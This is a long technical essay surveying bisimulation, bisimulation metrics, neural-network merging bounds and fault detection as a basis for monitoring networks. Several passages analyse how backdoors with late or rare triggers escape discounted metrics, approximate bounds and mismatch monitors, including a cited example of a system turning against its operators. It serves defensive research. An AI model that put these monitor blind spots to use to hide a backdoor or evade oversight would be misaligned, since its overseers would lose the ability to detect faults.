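A Markov chain moves from each state to the next at random, with fixed probabilities. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell published the corresponding condition, lumpability, in 1960. A chain is lumpable for a given grouping if all members of a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. They may divide that probability differently among the states of the destination group. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou later adapted the idea to chains whose states carry labels (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*). In these chains, two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probabilities of moving into each group.

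If fair coin flips supply the bits, the parity machine becomes a Markov chain. From (0, 0) it moves to a state with p = 1 half the time, but from (0, 4) it never does. The chain is therefore not lumpable when its states are grouped by parity. Refinement works as before, except that it compares probabilities instead of single successors, and again takes four rounds to separate all ten states. PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic systems, merges states with this kind of refinement.

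### Small errors in the probabilities

Lumpability requires probabilities to be exactly equal. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), first presented in 2004, shows how fragile this condition is with a system of four states. States s, t and u give no reward, and state v gives a reward r. State u never leads to v, while s and t each lead there with some probability. If r is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If r is one millionth, s and t are bisimilar only if their probabilities of reaching v are exactly equal. Probabilities in such models usually come from measurements or estimates, so they would match exactly only by chance.

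States with nearly equal probabilities can't simply be called equivalent, because near-equality isn't transitive. A state s may be close to t, and t close to u, without s being close to u. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, credit Jou and Smolka with proposing a metric instead, so that small differences add up along a chain of states.

Desharnais and colleagues' metric compares two processes using a large family of tests. Each test assigns each process a number between 0 and 1, and the distance between the processes is the largest difference on any test. This distance is zero exactly when the processes are bisimilar. A constant c, at most 1, discounts later steps. If one process takes a given step with probability p and the other takes it with probability q, their distance is c|p − q|. If both first take an extra step that always succeeds, the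 distance becomes c²|p − q|.

### The fixed-point formula

Ferns and colleagues developed a metric of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The usual model is a Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state drawn from the distribution P(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value V\* is the value under the best policy. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

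With the weights that Ferns and colleagues use in their experiments, the distance is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [(1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(s′, a))].

The first term compares immediate rewards. The second is a Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest total we can get when we move probability to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an amount p from state x to state y adds p × d(x, y) to the total. Suppose s leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each, and s′ leads to x with probability 0.6 and to y with probability 0.4. We have to move 0.1 of the probability, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × d(x, y). A small error in a probability therefore changes this term only slightly, whereas it would break exact bisimilarity.

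The distance d appears on both sides of the formula because d also measures how far probability has to move. To find d, we can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more future step, and after n rounds the result is within γⁿ of the solution. But each round requires solving a transport problem for every action and every pair of states, and the computation per round grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states.

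The distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ:

|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)/(1 − γ).

The proof is by induction on the number of future steps. The difference in value between two states is at most the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the difference in their expected future values. By the induction hypothesis, the distance between any two states bounds the difference in their future values, so the Wasserstein term bounds the discounted difference in expected future value.

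To build a smaller process, one can choose some seed states, assign every state within ε of a seed to that seed's group, and average the rewards and probabilities within each group. The optimal value of a state then differs from that of its group by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 10, the entire range of possible values, so it does not restrict the error at all. Ferns and colleagues also give a sharper bound based on average distances within groups. On a five-by-five grid, it followed the shape of the true error well, though it became looser as γ increased.

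Another metric tested on the same grid compares the probabilities of moving into each exact bisimulation group. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. At high γ, however, raising the tolerance led abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them, so the metric was little help in choosing a model of intermediate size.

### Distances in the parity machine

The formula simplifies if we treat the bits as actions, the output p as the reward and c as the discount. Two states with different outputs are a distance of 1 apart, because feeding both zeros keeps their outputs different forever. If two states have the same output, their distance is c times the largest distance between them after both read the same next bit.

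The distance between states (0, 0) and (0, 4) is c, because a single 1 makes their outputs differ. Starting from (0, 3), it takes two 1s, so the distance from (0, 0) is c². In general, the distance between (0, 0) and (0, q) is c^(5−q). The exponent is also the round in which partition refinement separates the two states. The metric therefore contains the same information as refinement, but in the form of a number that is smaller when the difference appears later.

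Suppose the error needs 30 ones in a row instead of five. The machine then has 60 states, and the distance between (0, 0) and (0, q) is c^(30−q). With c = 0.9, the distance between (0, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. If we use the states with q = 0 as seeds, a tolerance of 0.05 lets us merge (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 0) with (1, 1), but nothing else.

If each merged group steps as its seed does, merging these two pairs is enough to remove the fault. A 1 moves the reduced model from the group at parity 0 to the group at parity 1, and the next 1 moves it back, so it never gets past q = 1 and computes correct parity forever. It still has 58 states but can reach only two of them from its starting state. If we instead average within groups, as Ferns and colleagues do, a 1 leads on to q = 2 only half the time. The fault then occurs at a random point, after 30 ones on average.

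A monitor using this model would also locate the fault in the wrong place. When the true machine is in (0, 1) and reads a 1, it moves to (1, 2), but the reduced model predicts the group of (1, 0). These are about 0.05 apart, so a small mismatch appears whenever a string contains two ones in a row. There is no mismatch at the thirtieth 1, because the state with q = 29 still has its own group and the reduced step from that group reproduces the error exactly.

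To get a mismatch at the fault, we need the map from the first section, which drops the counter. That map merges (0, 0) with (0, 29), although they are 0.9 apart, the largest distance possible between two states with the same output. By this metric, our preferred specification is a very poor reduction, because the metric measures how well a merger preserves behaviour on every input, including the one that triggers the fault. If we took the largest distance only over bits that can occur in trusted strings, all states with the same parity would be at distance zero, and we could merge them safely.

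The value bound concerns the best achievable sum of rewards, so it doesn't help here. In the five-ones machine, (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same optimal value because the best plan from either state is to read one 1 and then only zeros, which never triggers the error.

A discount closer to 1 would keep the states further apart. With c = 0.99, (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the larger machine are about 0.75 apart. But if the fault needs 1,000 ones, the distance is below 0.0001 again. To choose c, a designer would have to know roughly how long a fault might take to appear, which nobody knows for an unknown backdoor. The system in Xu's example, which turns against its operators on day 50, has the same problem. With c = 0.9 and one step per day, it is only about 0.006 away on day 1 from a system that never does so.

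Averaging over inputs makes late faults even harder to see. With fair coin flips and no discount, (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the larger machine are 1/2²⁹ apart, or about two billionths, because that is the chance of 29 ones in a row. Desharnais and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a buffer that holds k packets with one that never fills up. The distance shrinks in proportion to (cpr)ᵏ, where r is the probability that the producer gets its turn and p is the probability that it then adds a packet. A small distance is reasonable for someone choosing a buffer size, since a rare overflow matters little, but a security monitor may exist to detect the rare case.

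### Removing the discount

Setting c = 1 creates other problems. In the parity machine with our rule, any two distinct states are then at distance 1, so the metric gives no more information than exact bisimulation. Desharnais and colleagues noticed something similar for random processes. If one process repeats an action forever and another stops with probability 1/n at each step, the discounted distance between them goes to zero as n grows. Without a discount, the distance is 1 for every n, because the second process will almost certainly stop eventually.

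Without a discount, the distance can also jump when transition probabilities change slightly, which is the fragility that metrics were meant to remove. For labelled Markov chains, the undiscounted distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of coordinating random runs from the two states, that the runs ever reach states with different labels. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which two states are 0.05 apart, but an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities raises the distance to 1. Such a jump is possible when the two runs can cycle forever through pairs of distinct but matching states, because a tiny difference on each cycle is then bound to show up eventually.

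They proved that the distance between two states has no jumps if and only if the runs can be coordinated so that, with probability 1, they reach either the same state or states with different labels. The coin-flip parity machine meets this condition because a shared 0 puts any two states of equal parity into the same state.

The test runs in polynomial time, but the systems in the experiments are still small. The largest model, a version of a data transmission protocol, had 173 states, and computing its distances took about 22 seconds on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Another model with only 41 states took over five minutes. In the 173-state model, only 8.3% of the pairs of states had a distance free of jumps.

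In reinforcement learning, the fixed-point formula may have infinitely many solutions without a discount. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, avoid this by defining the distance between two states as the value of a game. A challenger tries to expose a difference by picking one of the states and an action there. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair the possible next states. The challenger earns the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair. The game's value is unique even without a discount. They point out that people often adopt a discount for mathematical convenience, although it can change the problem by favouring short-term rewards.

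But the value may be infinite. If the matcher in the parity machine must use the same bit as the challenger, the challenger can feed ones until the error makes the outputs differ, then feed zeros and collect 1 at every step. Any two distinct states are then infinitely far apart. Zurek and colleagues describe one-directional distances that stay finite in many such systems. Some metrics in this family let the matcher answer with a different action, which suits an agent that can choose its actions. This is less useful for a monitor, which has to compare the network and the reduced model on the same input.

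The related paper *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) keeps the discount factor. It constructs a third decision process from two given ones. In the third process, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set, and the value of this process equals the distance between the original two. This connects bisimulation metrics to robust Markov decision processes, which have their own algorithms.

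### Learning the distance

A robot's camera can produce too many images to list, so for such systems researchers train a neural network to approximate the metric. In Deep Bisimulation for Control, a method by Zhang and colleagues, an encoder turns each observation into a vector, and training adjusts the encoder until the distance between two vectors roughly satisfies the fixed-point formula. The method uses the current policy's actions instead of the maximum over all actions, which would be hard to compute and often too pessimistic.

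According to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, the practical version breaks the conditions under which earlier work had proved that a unique metric exists. It uses a different Wasserstein distance and a learned model of the environment. (They also found that the vectors can collapse to a single point when rewards are rare.) They generalised the value bound to metrics whose discount c is smaller than the task's discount γ. When the reward term has weight 1, the bound becomes

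|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) + 2(γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c)).

The term added by using a short-sighted metric can be large. For γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9 it is 180, although values cannot exceed 100. Short-sighted metrics still did surprisingly well in their experiments. That is encouraging for training agents, but good average reward is weak evidence that a metric preserves rare differences.

Averaging over the current policy's actions can also hide differences between states. In an example from *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the action, and another always gives ½. The average rewards are equal, and the usual formula puts the two states at distance zero. The paper's revised formula compares the states action by action before averaging.

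These methods measure distances between states of the agent's environment. To specify a network's computation, we would need distances between its activations, with the next layer or time step in place of the environment's response. The 2026 paper *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* extends the idea beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. It builds on the same fixed point to study how consistently agents based on language models behave, but it still concerns the agents' behaviour rather than their activations.

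### Continuous systems

Control engineers have a version of bisimulation that allows errors without discounting later ones. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) relates the states of two systems by an approximate bisimulation of precision δ. If two states are related, their outputs differ by at most δ, and for every move either system can make, the other has a move with the same label that leads to related states again. So if the systems start in related states, their outputs stay within δ of each other forever. With δ = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

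Balanced truncation gives no such guarantee about individual moments. In the two-state system from the previous section, the commuting model keeps z = x₁ − 0.194x₂ and discards the other eigenvector's coordinate, w = 0.194x₁ + x₂, which follows w′ = −5.18w + 1.194u. If the system starts at rest and the input stays between −1 and 1, |w| never exceeds 0.231. The discarded coordinate adds 1.15w to the output, so the output error is at most 0.27 at every moment. The truncated model's error could briefly reach about 0.6 under such inputs, so the commuting model has the better guarantee for a monitor that checks each moment separately.

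In general, one can prove a precision by finding a bisimulation function, which takes a pair of states and is never smaller than the difference between their outputs. Whatever either system does, the other can respond so that the function doesn't increase. Its starting value therefore limits the output difference at all later times. Bisimulation functions resemble the Lyapunov functions engineers use to prove stability, and for linear systems both can be found by solving the same kind of equation.

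Girard and Pappas tested this by trying to prove that a linear system with 100 dimensions, six of them unstable, could never enter an unsafe region. Computing the reachable states of the full system took 51 seconds. A six-dimensional model took less than a second, but its error margin overlapped the unsafe region, so it couldn't prove the system safe. A ten-dimensional model took about four seconds, and its margin was small enough for the proof. The distance to the unsafe region determined how much error was acceptable. A specification for a neural network has no such obvious reference point, so it is harder to say what precision would be good enough.

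A continuous system can have a finite approximate model. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) shows how to construct a model of any chosen precision for systems that switch between several sets of equations, such as a power converter. The model has finitely many states if the original states stay within a bounded region. The system has to be incrementally stable, meaning that runs with the same switching pattern converge wherever they start. Replacing a state with a nearby representative introduces an error at every step, and incremental stability makes old errors fade instead of building up. The parity machine fails the corresponding condition, since two runs that start in (0, 0) and (1, 0) and read the same bits disagree forever. A recurrent network that has to remember something indefinitely would fail it for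 the same reason.

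## How large do proven errors become when neurons are merged in a deep network?

In a deep network, an error that a reduced model makes in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. Incremental stability would make these errors fade, but we have no general reason to expect trained networks to have it. To prove a limit on the final error, we need to know how much each layer can amplify errors in its input.

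### Merging identical neurons

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, extended bisimulation to feedforward networks. The groups in the previous section contained whole states. Here they contain neurons, so the reduced model keeps one number per group instead of one per neuron. Two neurons in the same layer may share a group if they meet three conditions:

- They have the same activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output.
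- They have the same bias, a constant that the neuron adds to that sum.
- For each group in the previous layer, the weights they receive from that group have the same total.

The individual weights may differ. Suppose two neurons form a group and both output x. In the next layer, one neuron receives their outputs with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2. Both receive 4x, so these two may also form a group. The reduced network has one neuron for each pair and connects them with a weight of 4.

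If we leave the input neurons ungrouped, grouped neurons in the first layer always have equal outputs. The same then holds for each later layer in turn. The abstraction map sends each group to its common value and commutes with every layer on all activations the network can produce.

Applying partition refinement to these three conditions again finds the smallest reduced network. The method is fast, but trained weights would rarely give exactly equal totals, so most networks probably have few neurons to merge.

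### Merging similar neurons

Prabhakar therefore also lets the biases and totals within a group differ by up to δ. The merged neuron takes its bias and totals from members of the group, so the reduced network depends on which members we choose. There may also be no single best grouping. With δ = 0.2, a neuron with an incoming weight of 1.0 can merge with one at 0.8 or one at 1.2, but the three cannot merge together because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by 0.4.

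Suppose each merged neuron's value is within ε of the value of every neuron in its group. After the next layer, the error is at most

ε′ = aε + b, where a = Lnw and b = L(gM + 1)δ.

L is the steepest slope of the activation function, and w is the largest absolute weight between the two layers. The previous layer has n neurons in g groups, and its largest absolute activation is M.

The first term carries the old error forward. A neuron adds up n inputs, each wrong by up to ε and multiplied by a weight no larger than w, so its sum is wrong by up to nwε. The second term is new error from the merging itself. Each of the g totals may be off by δ and multiplies a value of up to M, and the bias may also be off by δ. (Prabhakar takes M from the original network, but the proof needs the reduced network's activations, which can be larger.)

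If a and b are the same in every layer, applying the lemma k times gives

εₖ = aᵏε₀ + b(aᵏ⁻¹ + … + a + 1).

Both networks receive the same input, so ε₀ is zero and the bound is b(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1) for any a other than 1. Prabhakar's theorem has 2a in place of a because two neurons in a group may differ by twice the error of the merged neuron. But the proof of the lemma never uses the distance between those two neurons, so we can leave out the doubling.

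If a is below 1, the error never exceeds b/(1 − a), however deep the network is. But a also limits how far apart two different inputs can stay in the original network. With a = 0.5, any difference between them shrinks to at most 1/32 of its size after five layers. A useful deep network has to keep different inputs apart, so it will probably have a above 1.

### A network with five layers

An example network has 50 inputs between −1 and 1, followed by five layers of 100 neurons. Its largest weight is 0.1, and its activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve with outputs between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Prabhakar measures a weight matrix by its largest single entry, whereas the usual matrix norm of the same name adds up the absolute weights into each neuron. So a = 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10 for each layer that reads from 100 neurons.

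Suppose δ = 0.001 lets us merge each layer into 50 groups. Then b = (50 × 1 + 1) × 0.001 = 0.051.

| Layer | Proven bound with factor a | Proven bound with factor 2a | Typical error if signs were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 21 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 57 | 429 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 567 | 8,589 | 0.016 |

With a = 10, an error may grow 100,000-fold over five layers if each layer multiplies it by a, and 3.2 million-fold if the factor is 2a. Two tanh outputs can never differ by more than 2, so both bounds are useless from the third layer on.

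The last column gives a rough estimate that treats the signs of the weights and errors as random and independent. A sum of 100 terms of size 0.1ε with random signs is typically about √100 × 0.1ε = ε, so errors from earlier layers do not grow. Each layer adds a new error of about √51 × 0.001, or 0.007, and independent errors partly cancel. By the fifth layer, the proven bound is about 35,000 times the estimate.

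Trained weights aren't random, so the estimate could be badly wrong, and Prabhakar reports no experiments that would show the real error. Tenfold growth is possible, for example, if every weight is 0.1, the biases are zero, and the activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When all activations are positive, an error of ε in every neuron becomes 10ε in the next layer. But the activations grow tenfold too, so the error remains the same fraction of the signal. All neurons in a layer of this network are identical, so merging them introduces no error. A bound that uses only the size of the layer and its largest weight must cover such cases.

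The usual matrix norm would give a tighter bound. If the weights are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the absolute weights into a neuron add up to about 5, and the growth over five layers falls to a few thousand, which is still far from the typical error.

This growth occurs when the reduced network runs on its own. The mismatch we defined in the first section starts from the full network's true state at every step, so we apply the lemma only once. We can also measure ε, because it is now the largest distance between a neuron and its group's value in the current run. If ε is 0.01, the mismatch at the next layer is at most 10 × 0.01 + 0.051 = 0.151 at any depth. A monitor that compares individual steps can therefore use bounds that would be useless for predicting the final output.

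### Analysing both networks together

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, build one large network that contains both the original and the reduced one, instead of multiplying worst cases layer by layer. Both networks receive the same input and run side by side. If the reduced network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other.

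They then use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output the combined network can produce from a given set of inputs. The largest value in that set bounds the difference between the two networks. The method works for any pair with the same number of inputs and outputs, so the small network can come from ordinary training instead of merging. Xiang and Shao call the result an approximate bisimulation, but it compares only the final outputs, not the steps that produce them.

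One test compared a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons to a network with two layers of 10 that was trained to copy it. The proven bound on the difference between their outputs was 26.1, so given the small network's output, the large network's output is only known to lie within a band about 52 units wide.

A second test used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the reduced versions again had two layers of 10. Xiang and Shao tried to prove a safety property for 27 of these networks by checking the small versions with a safety margin equal to the error bound. This proved 18 of them safe and left nine undecided. Direct analysis of the originals showed that six of the nine were safe and three were not.

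The method succeeded for every safe network with a bound of 0.0254 or less and failed for every one with a bound of 0.0369 or more.

Checking the 27 small networks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. However, the nine undecided networks still need the original analysis, which accounts for 1,792 of those seconds, so the total falls by only about a fifth. That saving seems modest, although Xiang and Shao conclude that the method greatly reduces verification time. This estimate also excludes the time needed to compute the error bounds, which could be considerable because the combined network contains the whole original. The method makes more sense if one bound can be reused for many later checks.

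For a specification, we could put the subtraction after an inner layer instead of at the end. If the abstraction map is a simple network, reachability analysis would bound the mismatch at that layer over a chosen set of inputs. We would have to choose the set carefully. In the parity machine, the largest mismatch is 0 over strings without five ones in a row and 1 over all strings. For a real network, the trusted data are only a sample of points, and any region we draw around them may include inputs that trigger a fault.

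### Compact proofs

Neither method uses knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a limit on the largest error.

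The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the network works. An attention mechanism weighs the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the one just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof must assume that the unexplained part has the worst possible effect.

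| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all triples of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without separating out averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show that a little structure can double the proven accuracy for about the same amount of computation. To save time, these proofs find the worst case for two parts of the network separately, even when both depend on the same number, so the two worst cases may require different values of that number. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other, so that only the deviations from the average needed a separate worst case.

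Their most relevant result concerns the matrix that determines the attention weights, which is the product of several smaller matrices. One component, corresponding to the size of the number, accounts for almost all of this product and is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with this component therefore causes little error. But when they simplified each factor first and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the proven error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

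This is the same problem as in the five-layer example, but within a single layer. It depends on how many approximate parts are combined, and depth is only the most obvious source of them. Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which studies such estimates, funded the project. Such an estimate would resemble the last column of the five-layer table and could be far tighter than a proven bound. However, it would not rule out a rare input on which the errors add up instead of cancelling, and a backdoor's trigger could be such an input.

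### Later work on compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a network. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues had found some evidence that accuracy tightens the bound. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the single pattern in the explanation.

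Writing a proof by hand for each network and task is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate it with a crosscoder, a model trained to describe a network's activations at many layers using one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The error bound again grows from layer to layer:

new error ≤ K × old error + transition error.

K is the most the layer can amplify a difference, so it has the same role as a. To get the transition error, we reconstruct one layer's activations from the features, apply the real next layer, and compare the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of that next layer's activations. The reduced state is the list of feature strengths, which stays the same from layer to layer. This test resembles our commuting condition in reverse, since it goes from the reduced description back to the full one.

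Part of the transition error arises because several features affect the same neuron and their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Raising it to 92% increased the reconstruction error by a quarter.

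The bounds were informative within a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position in the text separately. They were still too loose to be informative for the whole model. The proof also does not fully cover attention or the steps that rescale activations.

Measured quality fell with depth as well. The reconstructions preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance but only 13% of the last layer's. The crosscoder reads the true activations at every layer, so this decline isn't simply early errors growing through later layers. Deeper layers may be harder to describe with a short list of features.

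Other recent work looks for narrower guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automatically discovering, with provable guarantees, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, called circuits.

### Is the exact case worth studying first?

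These results bear on the dispute in the comments on Jenner's *Research agenda*. The commenter who thought that exact results miss 90% of the work also gave such a result only a 20% chance of being useful. On this view, leaks and the problems they cause should be the main subject, and it is a mistake to define abstraction by exact commuting and treat everything else as an approximation to it.

Jenner wanted to start with the exact case, as long as its lessons carry over, and pointed to problems that already arise there, such as how to find consistent abstractions efficiently and how to apply them. Jenner had also begun to study leaky abstractions and was optimistic that most of the framework would still apply to them.

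Prabhakar's definition of approximate neuron merging becomes the exact definition when δ is zero. The guarantees carry over much less well, since exact merging has a unique smallest result and introduces no error at any depth, and neither is guaranteed for approximate merging. Partition refinement also finds the smallest exact merging efficiently, so almost all the remaining difficulty comes from approximation, as the commenter expected.

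Jenner's position is stronger for more general abstraction maps. Prabhakar's method can only group neurons within a layer, but a useful variable may be spread across many neurons in different proportions. Partition refinement does not search for such variables, even when an exact reduced model exists.

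## What can a mismatch between the network and the reduced model show?

If a search did find such a variable, along with a proof that a reduced model tracks it exactly on every input, the mismatch would be zero on every run, including runs on which a backdoor fires. A monitor using this model could never raise an alarm, so the absence of an alarm would not be evidence that the network was computing normally. For example, the parity machine's smallest exact model has all ten states and makes the same error as the machine at the fifth consecutive 1.

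The two-state parity counter can raise an alarm because it is exact only on the trusted strings, which never contain five ones in a row. The proof of exactness covers only those strings, so when the mismatch becomes 1, we can conclude only that the string isn't a trusted one. The output may still be correct, since two errors can cancel out.

If the reduced model is guaranteed to match the network on every input, there can therefore be no alarms. A guarantee that covers only trusted data doesn't apply to the runs that trigger alarms. Approximate guarantees reduce this problem but don't remove it. The runs covered by the error bound determine what we can conclude from an alarm or its absence.

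### A bound for every input

Suppose we have proved that the mismatch is at most β for every input. If a monitor measures a larger mismatch, one of the proof's assumptions must be false. In the five-layer tanh network from the previous section, if every neuron is within 0.01 of its group's value, the mismatch at the next layer is at most 0.151. The proof uses only the weights, the biases and the shape of tanh, so this limit holds for every input. A measured mismatch of 0.3 would mean either that the monitor has a bug or that the computer isn't running the network in the proof, perhaps because a memory error has changed a weight.

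Checking whether the mismatch exceeds its proven bound cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start. The bound was proved for those weights, so it already covers any mismatch the backdoor can cause.

Engineers use alarms of this kind to find broken parts. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describes the standard method for linear systems. A filter takes the commands sent to a machine and the machine's measured outputs, and computes a residual, which is roughly the part of the measurements that a model of the healthy machine doesn't predict. The residual should be near zero while the machine is healthy and clearly larger after a fault, so an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold.

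The designer chooses the filter so that commands and outside disturbances have no effect on the residual and noise has as little as possible. This works only if each fault has some effect that disturbances could not produce, which is usually the case when there are more measurements than disturbances. Noise limits how small a fault the filter can detect. If the noise has size at most δ, and even the weakest fault affects the residual η times as strongly as noise does, Varga puts the smallest detectable fault at δ/η. With δ = 0.1 and η = 20, that is 0.005. Because noise can partly cancel a fault's effect, certain detection may require a fault twice as large. The absence of an alarm therefore shows at most that any fault of the kinds the designer included is small. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) accordingly defines a single false-alarm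 rate for a detector, but defines its detection rate with respect to one particular fault.

The comparison with neural networks holds only in part. An engineer models a valve while it works, and the valve sticks later. A deployed network's weights do not change unless someone changes them, and the fault we are worried about is already there when we fit the reduced model. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial on monitoring networks that interpret images, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) treat the trained weights as fixed and leave hardware faults to ordinary safety engineering.

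The states the network passes through do change from one input to the next. Varga notes that engineers often derive linear models by approximating a nonlinear machine around one operating point. A healthy machine that moves far from that point can produce a large residual, which is a closer parallel to a network that receives an unfamiliar input.

### A bound for a set of states

Suppose instead that the mismatch is at most β for every state in some set S. A larger mismatch then proves that the run has left S, but a small one doesn't prove that it is still inside, because the reduced model may also be accurate outside S. For example, we might have proved the parity counter exact only for states with q at most 2. The string 1 1 1 takes the machine to q = 3, outside the set, but the mismatch is still zero whichever bit comes next.

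Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this reasoning for systems that switch between several sets of equations, such as the heating in a building. They call a run abnormal if the model could not have produced it with any combination of noise and parameters in the allowed ranges. This doesn't require a model of the fault, which helps because a system can fail in infinitely many ways. Some earlier methods simplified the computation by comparing the measurements with a larger set than the model could produce. These methods never raised false alarms, but they could miss a fault if the measurements fell in the extra part of the set.

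Even an exact check can guarantee detection only if we also have a model of the fault. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no T-step run could occur both with the fault and without it, and they say that only a limited class of systems and faults meets this condition. The parity machine's flaw is not T-detectable for any T, because the machine and a correct counter behave identically on a string of T zeros.

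They also say that a fault which never produces an abnormal run might not matter much in operation. That is reasonable for a heating system if its sensors measure the temperatures its owner cares about. The claim doesn't hold for ARC's vault, because the cameras there can show the same picture after a theft.

If we can test membership of S directly, we don't have to infer it from the mismatch. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that does this for one layer of a network. It records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the data set and widens each range slightly, so that the ranges together form a box. A verifier then tries to prove that no point in the box can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. If the proof succeeds, the monitor only has to check that the activations are inside the box. As long as it raises no alarm, the output is guaranteed not to be one the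 designer listed as unsafe. An alarm means only that the activations have left the box, and the output may still be safe.

When membership is this easy to test, the mismatch adds little, because the proof already limits it inside the set and the other alarm goes off for anything outside. The mismatch is more useful when the set is hard to describe, like the set of activations that a network's usual processing can produce. A box approximates such a set crudely, because two neurons can each be within their usual range in a combination that no trusted input produces.

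### What a whole run without alarms proves

If the mismatch is exactly zero at every step of a run, a reduced model that starts from the image of the network's first state will pass through the images of all the network's later states. The proof is by induction. If the reduced model is at α(m) when the network is at m, the reduced model moves to G(α(m)) and the network moves to a state with image α(F(m)). These are equal because the mismatch is zero. The argument doesn't use the trusted data, so it holds for any input. Whenever the parity machine completes a run without a mismatch, its output is the correct parity, even for a string nobody has tested.

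*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) applies the same argument to physical systems. Engineers can prove that a mathematical model of a controlled machine is safe, but the proof covers the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). ModelPlex turns the verified model into a monitor that checks, while the machine runs, whether the model allows each observed change.

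Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second. It may choose only flows with f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. With this rule, the level provably stays between 0 and m. The monitor takes two successive measurements and checks that

- the controller chose an allowed flow,
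- the new level equals the old level plus the flow times the elapsed time, and
- at most ε seconds passed and neither level is negative.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of successive measurements passes these checks, the current level is safe. Their software derives the checks from the model and proves them correct.

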